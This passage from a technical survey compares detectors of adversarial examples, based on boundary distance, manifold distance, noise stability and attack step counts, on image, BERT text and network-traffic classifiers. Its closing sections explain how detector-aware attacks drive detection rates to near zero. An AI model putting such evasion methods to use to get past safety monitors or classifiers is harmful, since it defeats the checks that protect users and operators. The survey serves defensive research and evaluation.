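When Zhao and colleagues raised $\kappa$ from 0 to 8, the average CLEVER score rose from about zero to 0.13 on CIFAR-10 and 0.17 on MNIST. These scores are a third of the clean average in the table for CIFAR-10, but only 5% of it for MNIST. The average $\ell_2$ perturbation grew from 0.41 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.71 to 2.53 on MNIST. An attacker can move adversarial examples farther from the boundary by using a larger perturbation, but on MNIST they have to move much farther to match the clean average.

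### A fixed-budget attack that goes past the boundary

Roth and colleagues got the opposite result on CIFAR-10, with adversarial images farther from the boundary than clean ones. They attacked a seven-layer convolutional network, 93.8% accurate on clean images, using PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and 20 steps. They then ran DeepFool from each image, with a binary search to land exactly on the boundary. The average $\ell_2$ distance to the nearest boundary was 0.37 for adversarial images and 0.27 for clean ones.

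They also followed the straight line from each clean image to its adversarial version. On average, the label changed 43% of the way along. If PGD changed every pixel value by the maximum allowed, this line would be 1.74 long, and the label would change about 0.75 from the clean image and 0.99 from the adversarial one. Both distances are roughly 2.7 times those that DeepFool found. PGD does not minimize the distance to the boundary, and it continued to change the image after the label had changed.

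Roth and colleagues conclude that a trivial difference in boundary distance can't explain why adversarial examples are detectable. This is right for their PGD attack, but they did not repeat the measurement for a minimum-norm attack, whose examples would have ended almost on the boundary.

A score based on the classifier's confidence can fail in the same way. Kalita and Singh (2026) tested PGD with a budget of only 2/255 in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* Treating low confidence as suspicious gave an AUROC of 0.37, so attacked images tended to get more confident predictions than clean ones. Reversing the rule would raise the AUROC to 0.63 but make the score worse at catching attacks that stop at the boundary.

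### Far-boundary examples in text

Attacks on text classifiers usually replace words or characters only until the predicted label changes. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, suspected that detectors were relying on the resulting closeness to the boundary. They measured closeness by the gap between the two highest class probabilities, since distance in input space has no obvious meaning for words. The examples that existing detectors caught had much smaller gaps than the ones they missed.

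Yin and colleagues then made "far-boundary" examples by continuing each attack until the wrong class had a probability of at least 0.9, or 0.7 on one dataset. They chose these values so that the average confidence would roughly match that of clean text. The next table gives results for TextFooler, a word-replacement attack, against the language model BERT on film-review sentences. The TPR is at an FPR of 10%:

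| Score | TPR, ordinary | TPR, far-boundary | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, far-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 64.0% | 31.2% | 0.880 | 0.819 |
| Density of features | 62.9% | 31.9% | 0.865 | 0.815 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 64.0% | 20.7% | 0.879 | 0.816 |
| ADDMU | 67.1% | 62.0% | 0.888 | 0.880 |

The older detectors lost much of their usefulness on far-boundary examples but still did better than chance. *ADDMU* describes them as worse than random guessing because their F1 scores fell below 50%, but that is the wrong baseline at this threshold. A detector that flags a random 10% of inputs has an F1 score of 17% on a balanced test set, while the three older detectors in the table scored 26% to 45%. Across all the datasets and attacks, their AUROC on far-boundary examples was between 0.63 and 0.93.

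Two of the scores that deteriorated measure distance from normal data. From the worked example in the plane, we would expect such scores to improve as an attack goes further. Yin and colleagues suggest that these scores, which they compute separately for each class, may just approximate the softmax probability. If so, pushing the text deeper into the wrong class also makes its features look more typical of that class.

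The *ADDMU* detector was more robust because it measures how predictions change when it randomly masks words or switches off parts of the network. Far-boundary attacks preserved the meaning of film-review sentences almost as well as ordinary attacks did. Human raters scored meaning preservation at 3.90 out of 5 for far-boundary attacks and 3.96 for ordinary ones.

### Treating distance from the boundary as suspicious

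*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) builds on theoretical arguments that almost every natural image in a high-dimensional space is close to a decision boundary. Its detector uses two criteria. The first adds Gaussian noise and flags the image if the class probabilities change too much. The second counts how many gradient steps an attack needs to change the label, either to a randomly chosen class or to any other class, and flags the image if the attack needs too many. *Attack as Defense* also counts attack steps, but flags inputs that need too few.

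One test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-101. The ordinary attack aimed to swap the probabilities of the true class and the target class, so the classifier would be about as confident in the wrong label as it had been in the right one. Both the clean images and these adversarial images needed very few steps to reach a random class, so the step count did not distinguish them. The noise test separated them perfectly.

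When the attack also tried to make the image stable under noise, the noise test stopped working after about 100 optimisation steps. But the attacked images had moved deeper into the wrong class and needed more steps to leave it. After 400 optimisation steps, the middle 40% of the step counts for clean and attacked images hardly overlapped. The two tests are meant to be hard to pass together, because moving an image away from the boundary makes it more stable under noise but raises its step count.

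Yu and colleagues say that CIFAR-10 violates both of their assumptions. Their CIFAR-10 network tolerated noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, compared with 0.1 for their ImageNet network. They argue that clean CIFAR-10 images are farther from the boundary because they have fewer dimensions. Many of these images also needed an excessive number of steps to reach any other class. Yu and colleagues attribute this to saturated class probabilities, so a high step count can result from an unhelpful gradient or a distant boundary.

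### Looking in many directions

In *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, He, Li and Song (2018) searched outwards from each image until the label changed, in 1,568 directions for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. They measured distance as the root-mean-square change per pixel value and checked the label at fixed intervals, equivalent to about 0.56 in $\ell_2$ on MNIST and 0.43 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 interval is larger than both average distances Roth and colleagues found, so this method shows the broad shape of the region around an image but can't find its nearest boundary.

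"Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples" compared clean images with images from three attacks: the one-step method, Carlini and Wagner's attack with $\kappa = 0$, and the paper's own attack, OptMargin. OptMargin looks for the smallest perturbation that leaves 20 points misclassified: the image itself and 19 copies shifted in random directions. It stops once all 20 are barely misclassified, which leaves some room around the image. Its average perturbation was 37% larger than Carlini and Wagner's on CIFAR-10 and a little over twice as large on MNIST.

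The Carlini–Wagner images were close to their original class in most of the random directions. OptMargin images were farther from the boundary, but overall they were still less stable under noise than clean images. On MNIST, no threshold on either the minimum or the median distance accurately separated OptMargin images from clean ones.

He and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network on the full sorted list of distances, together with how often the search ran into each neighbouring class. For a normally trained MNIST classifier, the results depended on which attack supplied the training examples:

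| Detector trained on | Clean images flagged | Carlini–Wagner missed | OptMargin missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.0% | 1.0% | 74.1% |
| OptMargin | 9.6% | 0.6% | 7.2% |

An image's surroundings contain useful information, but a detector trained on attacks that end at the boundary misses most attacks that go past it. One-step attacks were even harder to detect, and a detector trained on them missed 32.9% on CIFAR-10 and flagged 20.0% of clean images. The search is also slow, taking about 70 seconds per image in the slowest experiment.

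### Far from the boundary but unstable under noise

Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, measure persistence, the largest amount of Gaussian noise at which an input keeps its label at least 70% of the time. For VGG16 on ImageNet photographs of goldfinches, average persistence was 0.0146 for clean images and 0.0011 for adversarial ones. Their attacks included PGD, the kind of attack that left images farther from the boundary in Roth and colleagues' test.

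Both findings can be true, because noise and a minimum-norm search measure different things. If the boundary is flat and a distance $b$ away, noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ preserves the label with probability $\Phi(b/\sigma)$, so the persistence is about $1.9b$. A clean image 0.27 from such a boundary has a persistence of 0.51. Suppose an adversarial image is at the centre of a ball of radius 0.37 that the classifier labels wrongly. In 3,072 dimensions, noise moves the image by about $\sigma\sqrt{3072}$, so the image leaves the ball once $\sigma$ exceeds roughly 0.007. The adversarial image is farther from the boundary than the clean image, but its persistence is more than 70 times smaller.

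Real boundaries show signs of this asymmetry, although they are neither perfectly flat nor spherical. Roth and colleagues found that the original class surrounds adversarial images in a cone-like shape, and their detector uses noise instead of distance. On the network where distance gave the opposite of the expected result, the detector caught 95.0% of PGD examples and flagged 0.8% of clean images. Kalita and Singh found the same contrast when they measured how stable the prediction was under six mild changes, such as a slight rotation or blur. Stability gave an AUROC of 0.83 against the attack for which confidence gave 0.37.

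Adversarial examples can also be more stable than clean images. On MNIST, Bell and colleagues used a minimum-norm attack on networks of different sizes. Persistence was 0.79 for clean images and 0.09 for adversarial ones in a network with 512 convolutional channels, but 1.92 and 12.22 in a heavily regularised single-layer network. They explain that fooling such simple networks required changes so large that the altered images were often more stable than natural ones.

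### Why the measurements conflict

Studies disagree mostly because their attacks stop at different points. Feinman and colleagues' dropout uncertainty depended on the stopping point in the same way. The perturbation budget alone doesn't predict whether adversarial images lie closer to the boundary than clean ones. Zhao and colleagues' one-step attack had a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), yet its images were slightly closer on average. Roth and colleagues' PGD attack had a smaller budget but took 20 steps, and its images ended up farther away.

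The other cause is that clean inputs lie farther from the boundary on some datasets than on others. By the same CLEVER measure, clean MNIST images were nine times as far from the boundary as clean CIFAR-10 images, so adversarial examples can lie at the same distance on both datasets and stand out only on MNIST. Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affects boundary distance much more than architecture or test accuracy does, and adversarial training increases that distance. A claim that adversarial examples are "close to the boundary" should therefore specify the attack, the classifier and how it was trained.

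### One-sided and two-sided thresholds

Suppose that minimum-norm attacks all end closer to the boundary than any clean input, high-confidence attacks all end farther away, and the two kinds of attack are equally common. Boundary distance then has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, even though the three groups don't overlap, because it ranks every minimum-norm attack as more suspicious than the clean inputs and every high-confidence attack as less suspicious. A one-sided threshold can't catch both kinds of attack without also flagging every clean input.

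A two-sided rule accepts inputs within a range of distances and flags those on either side, which would separate these groups perfectly. When the groups overlap, it has to divide the permitted false alarms between the two ends. As an illustration, let the logarithm of the clean distances follow a normal distribution, and let each attack shift it without changing its spread. With an FPR of 5%, the one-sided rule flags inputs more than 1.645 standard deviations below the clean mean. The two-sided rule flags those more than 1.96 away in either direction. Their TPRs are:

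| Average position of attacked inputs | One-sided rule | Two-sided rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations closer | 64% | 52% |
| 0.5 standard deviations farther | 2% | 8% |
| 2 standard deviations farther | 0% | 52% |

The two-sided rule catches distant attacks but misses some nearby ones that a one-sided rule would catch. It detects few adversarial examples that lie only slightly farther from the boundary than clean inputs, as Roth and colleagues' PGD examples did on average.

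Clean images can vary widely in their distance from the boundary. According to the ten-step search that Zhang, Zhu and colleagues ran on their CIFAR-10 network, a rule that accepted only distances between 0.05 and 0.5 would reject 22.6% of clean images and still accept an adversarial image at 0.37. A second threshold also wouldn't help with the longer attack in the worked example, because the adversarial image is at the same distance as its clean source.

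Yu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by using the noise test for attacks near the boundary and the step count for those far from it. They can't flag low step counts because clean ImageNet images also have them. Against attackers unaware of the detector, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03, the combined rule caught 97.6% of PGD examples and 98.1% of Carlini–Wagner examples at an FPR of 5%. With a budget of 0.1, these rates fell to 89.6% and 57.0%. The rule also takes about five seconds per clean image, mostly because the limit on the step count has to be high enough to let clean images through.

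## Comparisons of the two criteria on the same data

The position of adversarial examples relative to the data manifold and the decision boundary varies so much between attacks that ranking the two criteria requires computing both kinds of score on the same classifier and the same inputs. Few studies do this, and those that do replace at least one of the distances with a proxy that is easier to compute.

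### Two scores for network traffic

In *MANDA* (2021, with a longer version in 2023), Wang, Chen and colleagues built a detector of each kind for an intrusion detection system, a classifier that labels network traffic as benign or malicious. An attacker who disguises malicious traffic still needs it to work, so they expect the altered traffic to stay close to the malicious data even when the classifier labels it benign. This is nearly the opposite of the usual manifold argument.

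Their "manifold" score therefore measures disagreement between two labellings and is not a distance. A method that spreads known labels to nearby points and along clusters gives the input a list of class probabilities $p$, and the classifier gives it another list, $q$. The score is

$$\|p\| + \|q\| - \|p+q\|.$$

With Euclidean norms, this is 0 when the lists are identical and 0.59 when each list assigns probability 1 to a different class. An input far from all clean data scores 0 if both methods give it the same probabilities.

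In the worked example in the plane, a second labeller that gave every point the true class of the nearest clean data would disagree with the classifier on all three attacks, including the on-manifold error, and agree with it on both clean points. Its disagreements would therefore detect every attack without flagging a clean point, which neither distance did. But this assumes the labeller is right wherever an attack fools the classifier, and a defender who had such a labeller could use it as the classifier.

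For the boundary score, Wang and colleagues add Gaussian noise of a fixed size to $N$ copies of the input and compare the resulting probabilities $q_i$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|q_i\| - \left\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\right\|.$$

The score is 0 if the noise changes nothing and 0.29 if the classifier assigns half the copies to one class and half to another, each with full confidence. It measures stability under noise, which can differ greatly from the distance to the nearest boundary, as Roth and colleagues' PGD examples showed.

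Each threshold is the 95th percentile of clean inputs' scores, which gives a false positive rate of about 5%. The combined detector, MANDA, feeds both scores to a logistic regression trained on clean inputs and adversarial examples.

### Detection rates on NSL-KDD

The main test used NSL-KDD, a public set of connection records, and a small network that separates denial-of-service attacks from normal traffic using 121 features. The attacker could alter only numerical features that don't affect what the traffic does, and each by at most 5% of its range. Carlini and Wagner's attack still cut the network's accuracy from 90.6% to 42.7%. Wang and colleagues mixed the successful adversarial examples with an equal number of clean records. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 5%, followed by the AUROC:

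| Detector | One-step | Iterative | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement ("manifold") | 94.0% / 0.979 | 98.4% / 0.971 | 98.4% / 0.981 |
| Noise ("boundary") | 17.3% / 0.847 | 27.9% / 0.934 | 71.0% / 0.944 |
| MANDA (both) | 92.9% / 0.977 | 98.0% / 0.973 | 95.9% / 0.985 |
| Kernel density with dropout | 12.6% / 0.898 | 14.8% / 0.902 | 28.1% / 0.912 |

The disagreement score has by far the higher TPR at this FPR. The paper's abstract reports a TPR of 98.41% for MANDA, and its introduction gives that figure as the result on Carlini and Wagner's attack. In the results table, however, 98.41% is the TPR of the disagreement score alone on the iterative attack, and MANDA's TPR on Carlini and Wagner's attack is 95.93%.

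It isn't clear why the disagreement score does so well. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues tested other classifiers on adversarial examples made for the network. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which also labels an input by the data around it, was right on only 33% to 51% of them. There are two classes, so if these examples had all fooled the network, the nearest-neighbour classifier agreed with the network's wrong answer on about half or more. Label spreading may be much more robust than nearest neighbours, or the score may pick up differences in confidence where the labels agree. For example, if the network is certain that an input is benign and label spreading gives it a 70% probability, the score is 0.035, which could exceed the threshold if the two methods nearly always match on clean traffic.

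### Several classes and one noise scale

CICIDS, a newer traffic dataset, has benign traffic and 12 types of attack, and Wang and colleagues trained one network to tell them all apart. The adversarial examples were malicious traffic altered to look benign. This table gives the AUROC, followed by the FPR at which each detector catches 95% of them:

| Detector | One-step | Iterative | Carlini and Wagner |
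|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0.979 / 9.1% | 0.980 / 9.4% | 0.964 / 3.8% |
| Noise | 0.655 / 82.8% | 0.655 / 82.7% | 0.849 / 18.6% |
| MANDA (both) | 0.964 / 6.7% | 0.969 / 7.0% | 0.976 / 2.5% |
| Kernel density with dropout | 0.922 / 41.9% | 0.912 / 43.9% | 0.827 / 65.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the noise score's collapse to using one noise scale for classes with unequal gaps between them. In their example, two inputs are both 0.8 from their nearest boundary. One lies between classes 1 apart, so 0.8 is far from the boundary for that gap. The other lies between classes 100 apart, so 0.8 is very close. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 makes both inputs look suspicious, and noise of 0.2 makes neither look so.

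The example is an objection to boundary distance itself, because an exact solver would return 0.8 for both inputs, and no threshold on that number could separate them. A detector would have to divide the distance by the gap between the classes involved.

To check their explanation, Wang and colleagues trained three two-class networks on the same dataset, each separating one type of attack from benign traffic. Against one-step attacks, the noise score's AUROC rose from 0.655 to between 0.892 and 0.950. This supports the explanation, although a two-class task is also easier in other ways. In their introduction, Wang and colleagues list noise scaled to each class gap as a contribution, but they use constant noise in the experiments and leave the scaling to future work.

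### Handwritten digits and more confident attacks

The two scores performed much more similarly on MNIST, where an encoder first reduced each image to 64 features. Both had an AUROC of 0.969 under Carlini and Wagner's attack, which should suit a boundary detector best because it is designed to find the smallest perturbation. The disagreement score's AUROC was higher by 0.007 under the iterative attack, 0.017 under the few-pixel attack JSMA and 0.052 under the one-step attack.

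Wang and colleagues also varied how far Carlini and Wagner's attack went on NSL-KDD. They set the wrong class's lead over the true class, in probability, to four values and measured the AUROC:

| Lead of the wrong class | Disagreement | Noise | MANDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.965 | 0.932 | 0.952 |
| 20% | 0.965 | 0.930 | 0.957 |
| 40% | 0.965 | 0.903 | 0.971 |
| 80% | 0.969 | 0.895 | 0.980 |

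As confidence rises, the noise score gets worse and the disagreement score gets slightly better. These are the same directions as for boundary distance and manifold distance in the worked example, but the disagreement score can improve without the input moving relative to the data. For example, if label spreading gives the true class a probability of 0.9 throughout while the network's probability for the wrong class rises from 0.55 to 0.9, the disagreement score rises from 0.12 to 0.40 only because the network's output changed.

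### Attack cost against density and intrinsic dimensionality

*Attack as Defense*, the detector that counts how many steps an attack needs to change an input's label, did better against scores based on normal data. Zhao and colleagues compared it with Feinman and colleagues' density detector and with local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), using the networks and attacks that came with those methods. These are the AUROC values when the detector counts steps of the iterative attack BIM:

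| Dataset and attack | Step count | Density | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one-step | 0.992 | 0.827 | 0.916 |
| MNIST, iterative | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.970 |
| MNIST, JSMA | 0.992 | 0.986 | 0.966 |
| MNIST, Carlini and Wagner | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-10, one-step | 0.712 | 0.702 | 0.789 |
| CIFAR-10, iterative | 0.864 | 0.826 | 0.850 |
| CIFAR-10, JSMA | 0.955 | 0.842 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner | 0.998 | 0.922 | 0.980 |

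The step count has the best result in every row except one-step attacks on CIFAR-10, where LID is clearly better. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the CIFAR-10 network's low accuracy is the reason. On a more accurate CIFAR-10 network, the step count's AUROC against one-step attacks was 0.899. They did not run density or LID on that network, so it is unclear whether LID would still have done better.

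The ranking also depends on which attack the boundary-distance detector uses to estimate distance. When it counts steps of the boundary attack, which uses only predicted labels, it does worse than the density detector on three of the four MNIST attacks. Changing the estimation method doesn't change the inputs or their true boundary distances, so the difference comes entirely from the estimator.

### Feature spread and noise response in batches

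*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an even comparison. It runs one statistic of each kind on the same networks and fits neither to adversarial examples. Its method tests whether a batch of queries, taken as a whole, differs from a reference set of clean inputs.

On the manifold side, they reason that leaving the manifold changes how widely a batch's features spread. Let $k$ be a Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for two identical lists of features and close to 0 for distant ones. The spread of a set of inputs with features $\phi(x)$, and the statistic that compares the clean and query sets, are

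$$V = 1 - \mathbb{E}\,[k(\phi(x), \phi(x'))], \qquad (V_{\text{clean}} - V_{\text{query}})^2,$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are two random members of the set. On the boundary side, they add slight noise to every input 200 times, record how its features vary together, and compare these patterns between the clean and query sets. A permutation test sets each threshold. It repeatedly shuffles the clean and query inputs together and finds the value that only 5% of the shuffled splits exceed.

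In a test with a two-dimensional classifier, each statistic responded only to the property it was meant to measure. Widening the spread of the queries raised the spread statistic from 0.004 to 0.218 and left the noise statistic at 0. Moving the queries closer to the boundary, from a distance of 0.5 to 0.02, raised the noise statistic from 0 to 1.64 and hardly changed the spread statistic.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, the spread statistic won at small budgets. The table gives the share of batches that each statistic flagged when all 50 inputs were adversarial:

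| Attack | Spread, budget 1/255 | Noise, budget 1/255 | Spread, budget 2/255 | Noise, budget 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 79.4% | 31.1% | 83.5% | 30.3% |
| Iterative (BIM) | 21.1% | 12.5% | 98.4% | 27.4% |
| PGD | 65.3% | 25.1% | 68.7% | 25.7% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 50.7% | 23.4% | 75.6% | 19.2% |
| AutoAttack | 26.1% | 22.2% | 100% | 75.2% |

At budgets of 4/255 and above, both statistics flagged at least 94% of batches for every attack, and the noise statistic did very slightly better on one-step attacks. The spread statistic also detected one-step attacks on a vision transformer less reliably.

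These results favour the manifold criterion, but a change in spread is only indirect evidence that inputs have left the manifold. A batch could move off the manifold in one direction without spreading out, and harmless changes in the data can also alter the spread. Zhou and colleagues tested both statistics on batches of clean images from CIFAR-10.1, a later collection made to resemble CIFAR-10. The spread statistic flagged 9.8% of these batches and the noise statistic 7.8%, when both should have flagged 5%. The noise statistic is also limited because it uses a single noise size, as MANDA does. In their sensitivity tests, Zhou and colleagues varied the number of noisy copies and the kernel width, but not the noise size.

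### Combining the two criteria

The two criteria tend to fail on different attacks, so a defender might expect to gain by using both. Zhao and colleagues tested this on MNIST by combining their step-count detector with MagNet's autoencoder, which flags inputs it reconstructs badly. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack with the confidence parameter $\kappa$ between 0 and 20 and allowed perturbations with an $\ell_2$ norm of up to 8.4, which is equivalent to changing every pixel by 0.3.

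At $\kappa = 0$ the autoencoder missed about 21% of the adversarial examples, while the step count caught them all. At $\kappa = 20$ the autoencoder caught them all and the step count missed about 3%. Together they caught every example at every setting.

MNIST is a favourable dataset for this test, because its clean images are so far from the boundary that even high-confidence adversarial examples look close to it. The step count alone was perfect up to $\kappa = 15$, so the autoencoder could add little. Zhao and colleagues also give no false positive rate for the pair in this test. If the defender rejects any input that either detector flags, the combined rate is at least as high as the higher of the two individual rates. It would therefore be at least about 10%, because they set the step count's threshold to flag 10% of clean inputs.

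MANDA's logistic regression gave mixed results. On NSL-KDD, adding the noise score to the disagreement score lowered the TPR at an FPR of 5% under all three attacks, by between 0.4 and 2.5 percentage points. On CICIDS, the combination produced about a quarter to a third fewer false alarms than the disagreement score alone when catching 95% of attacks, even though the noise score was nearly useless there on its own. A poor score can still help if it correctly classifies inputs that the better score misclassifies. Logistic regression fits all its training examples at once and doesn't optimize for a particular FPR, so it can improve the detector at one threshold and harm it at another.

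Zhou and colleagues found that the benefit of combining the spread and noise statistics depends on how they are weighted. At a PGD budget of 1/255, in a test with a larger clean reference set, the spread statistic alone flagged 76.9% of adversarial batches. Adding the two statistics with equal weights reduced this to 75.2%, and a weighting that allows for the correlation between them raised it to 79.7%. But when only 10 of the 50 inputs in a batch were adversarial, with a budget of 4/255, that weighting flagged 35.0% of batches, compared with 77.8% for the spread statistic alone. The noise statistic alone flagged 6.6%, barely above the false alarm rate, so including it mostly added random variation.

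### Tuning, weak estimators and AUROC

Some of these comparisons are less even than they appear in the tables. LID needs adversarial examples to set the weights of its layers, whereas the step count's AUROC involves no such fitting, so tuning on known attacks may have helped LID in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. Tuning and set-up can affect results more than the choice of criterion does. LID's results, for example, differed widely between Ma and colleagues' tests and Lee and colleagues' tests.

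A weak estimator can also make a criterion look bad. *MANDA* and *USAD* both represent the boundary criterion by noise of one fixed size, and it loses in both. In *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, the manifold criterion was at a disadvantage instead. The paper's own detector, which measures how much a prediction changes under added noise, beat a Mahalanobis score that was at a disadvantage on the vision transformer. In each case the winner was the kind of score that the researchers had put more work into. The same is true of Zhao and colleagues, whose step count beat two older methods. ContraNet's comparison with the certified boundary detectors is also inconclusive, since those detectors caught more attacks but rejected more clean images.

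AUROC can hide a difference that matters in use. On NSL-KDD under the iterative attack, the noise score's AUROC of 0.934 is not far below the disagreement score's 0.971. At an FPR of 5%, however, the noise score detects 27.9% of attacks and the disagreement score 98.4%. The noise score detects 98.6% when the permitted FPR is 15%, so roughly a tenth of the clean records must look about as unstable as the attacks do. These may be largely the records that the network misclassified, which made up 9.4% of the clean test set, since misclassified inputs probably tend to lie near the boundary.

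Choosing a detector by AUROC can lead to the wrong choice. On CICIDS under one-step attacks, the disagreement score has a higher AUROC than MANDA, but MANDA raises fewer false alarms when both catch 95% of attacks.

### How many alarms are real

Even the better score on NSL-KDD would be hard to use if attacks were rare. Let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are adversarial. The share of alarms that are real is

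$$\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

Wang and colleagues tested on equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs ($\pi = 0.5$). At a TPR of 98.4% and an FPR of 5%, about 95% of the inputs flagged in such a test are adversarial. If only one input in 1,000 were adversarial, a million inputs would contain 1,000 attacks, and the detector would flag 984 of them along with 49,950 of the 999,000 clean inputs. Only 1.9% of the flagged inputs would then be adversarial, and raising the TPR to 100% would barely change this. For half of the flagged inputs to be adversarial, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.1%, a fiftieth of the 5% at which Wang and colleagues compared their detectors.

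Two scores can help here if the defender raises an alarm only when both flag the input. Under Carlini and Wagner's attack, the scores have TPRs of 98.4% and 71.0%. If their errors are independent, the combined FPR is 0.25% and the TPR is 69.9%, and about 22% of alarms are real. Raising an alarm when either score flags the input would catch 99.5% of attacks, but only 1.0% of alarms would be real. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because both scores are likely to flag a clean input that is hard for the classifier. The "both" rule also misses every attack that evades either score, so it loses the benefit of pairing criteria that fail on different attacks.

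Testing inputs in batches has the same problem. At one attack per 1,000 inputs, about 95% of batches of 50 contain no attack, and nearly all the rest contain exactly one. For batches with one PGD example among 50 inputs and a budget of 8/255, Zhou and colleagues measured a detection rate of 5.0%, the same as the false alarm rate they allow, so an alarm doesn't help distinguish such a batch from a clean one. Batch testing becomes useful when an attacker sends many adversarial inputs. With 10% of inputs adversarial, the combined test flagged 65% of batches of 50 and 96% of batches of 1,000.

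## What happens when the attacker knows the detector

The comparisons in the previous section used attacks that took no account of the detector. Such a test records the score of whichever adversarial example the attack happened to reach. An attacker who knows the detector can look instead for the least suspicious input that still gets a wrong label. If $S(x')$ is the suspicion score and $y$ the true class, the number that matters is

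$$\min_{x'} S(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\| \leq \varepsilon, \;\; \hat{k}(x') \neq y.$$

An ordinary attack within the budget gives only an upper bound on this minimum. A detector can have an AUROC of 0.99 because the tested attack always leaves the data manifold, or always stops at the decision boundary, even if many other misclassified inputs within the budget do neither. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) found that many published detectors failed against attacks designed to evade them.

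### What evasion costs

Suppose the two detectors in the plane example keep their thresholds of 0.1. This table gives the shortest move that fools the classifier without changing the true class and gets past the detector:

| Detector to evade | From (1.3, 0) | From (0.4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.196 | 0.020 |
| Boundary | 0.296 | 0.120 |
| Manifold | 0.510 | 0.020 |
| Both | 1.015 | 0.149 |

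The boundary detector adds 0.1 in both columns. In general, an exact boundary detector with threshold $\tau$ adds at least $\tau$ to the size of the smallest successful attack, because $b(x) + b(x') \leq \|x-x'\|$ and the detector accepts $x'$ only if $b(x') \geq \tau$. A threshold equal to the attacker's budget therefore rules out evasion, but a threshold low enough to keep false alarms rare adds little to the size of the attack needed.

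How much longer an attack must be to stay near normal data depends on the starting input. From (1.3, 0), the attack becomes 2.6 times as long, because the classifier is much harder to fool by moving along the data than by moving across them. From (0.4, 0), the attack gets no longer, because the smallest attack already ends within 0.1 of the manifold. An average increase in length can hide many inputs where there is no increase.

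Carlini and Wagner measured how much more their attack had to change an image to evade each of Feinman and colleagues' two scores, kernel density and dropout uncertainty. On MNIST, the average $\ell_2$ change rose from 2.05 without a detector to 3.81 for examples that evaded the density score and 3.68 for those that evaded the dropout score. People begin to notice changes of that size. On CIFAR-10, the changes that evaded the dropout score were about five times as large as those made without a detector, but at an $\ell_2$ size of 1.1 they were still imperceptible. The density score failed on CIFAR-10 even against an attacker unaware of it, because 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than their originals.

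Going further past the boundary may even suit an attacker who wants a confident wrong answer, and higher confidence also weakened *MANDA*'s noise score.

### Mahalanobis detection from 100% to 0%

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, from July 2026, reverses the usual definition by making large, visible changes that leave the model's label unchanged, even when a person can no longer recognise the picture. On CIFAR-10, with changes of about 12 in $\ell_2$ and an FPR of 5%, a Mahalanobis detector flagged all of these examples, but none once the attacker took the detector into account. At least 99% of the images still kept their label, and the changes were no smaller. A second detector, fitted to different clean images, also flagged none, so the attacker didn't need to know the exact parameters.

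The attacker gave up nothing to evade the detector here, partly because its changes had a minimum size but no maximum. The result therefore doesn't show what an attacker limited to slight changes would have to give up, but it does show a weakness in measuring manifold distance through features. In a pilot, five people correctly named only 9% of standard examples with changes of about this size. Such images are presumably far from the manifold of clean photographs, yet the attacker found versions whose features looked normal, so it didn't need to return to the manifold in pixel space.

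### Small perturbations

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, ran a more conventional test in November 2026, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and a separate attack for each detector. The datasets were CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes). These are the TPRs at an FPR of 5%:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
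| Mahalanobis, ignoring correlations | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Highest class probability | 0.5% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Energy, computed from all the logits | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| Trained verifier | 38.8% | 41.7% | 46.9% |

On CIFAR-10 the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.006, meaning that attacked images almost always scored as more normal than clean ones. Reversing the rule would not fix the detector, because an attacker who can push the score that far could presumably stop at a typical value. The two confidence scores are only loosely related to boundary distance, and the test included no detector that estimates that distance directly.

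The verifier is a second network that starts as a copy of the classifier and is trained to give the original label to adversarial examples designed to fool both networks. It flags an input when it assigns a low probability to the classifier's answer, rather than measuring either distance. Without this training, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.817 to 0.010. The verifier thus works because it is more robust than the classifier it checks, and it works only against the kind of change it trained on. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, which was not part of the training, it caught 62.0% of adversarial examples on STL-10 but only 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on SVHN.

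A test from October 2026 had a much milder result. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) applied Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance, kernel density and LID to CLIP's image features. Under detector-aware attacks, average AUROCs were between 0.65 and 0.75. CLIP may be harder to attack in this way, but the search may also have been weaker. In the October paper's standard settings, PGD took 20 steps on CIFAR-10, compared with 80 in the November test.

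### An attack that lost most of its effect

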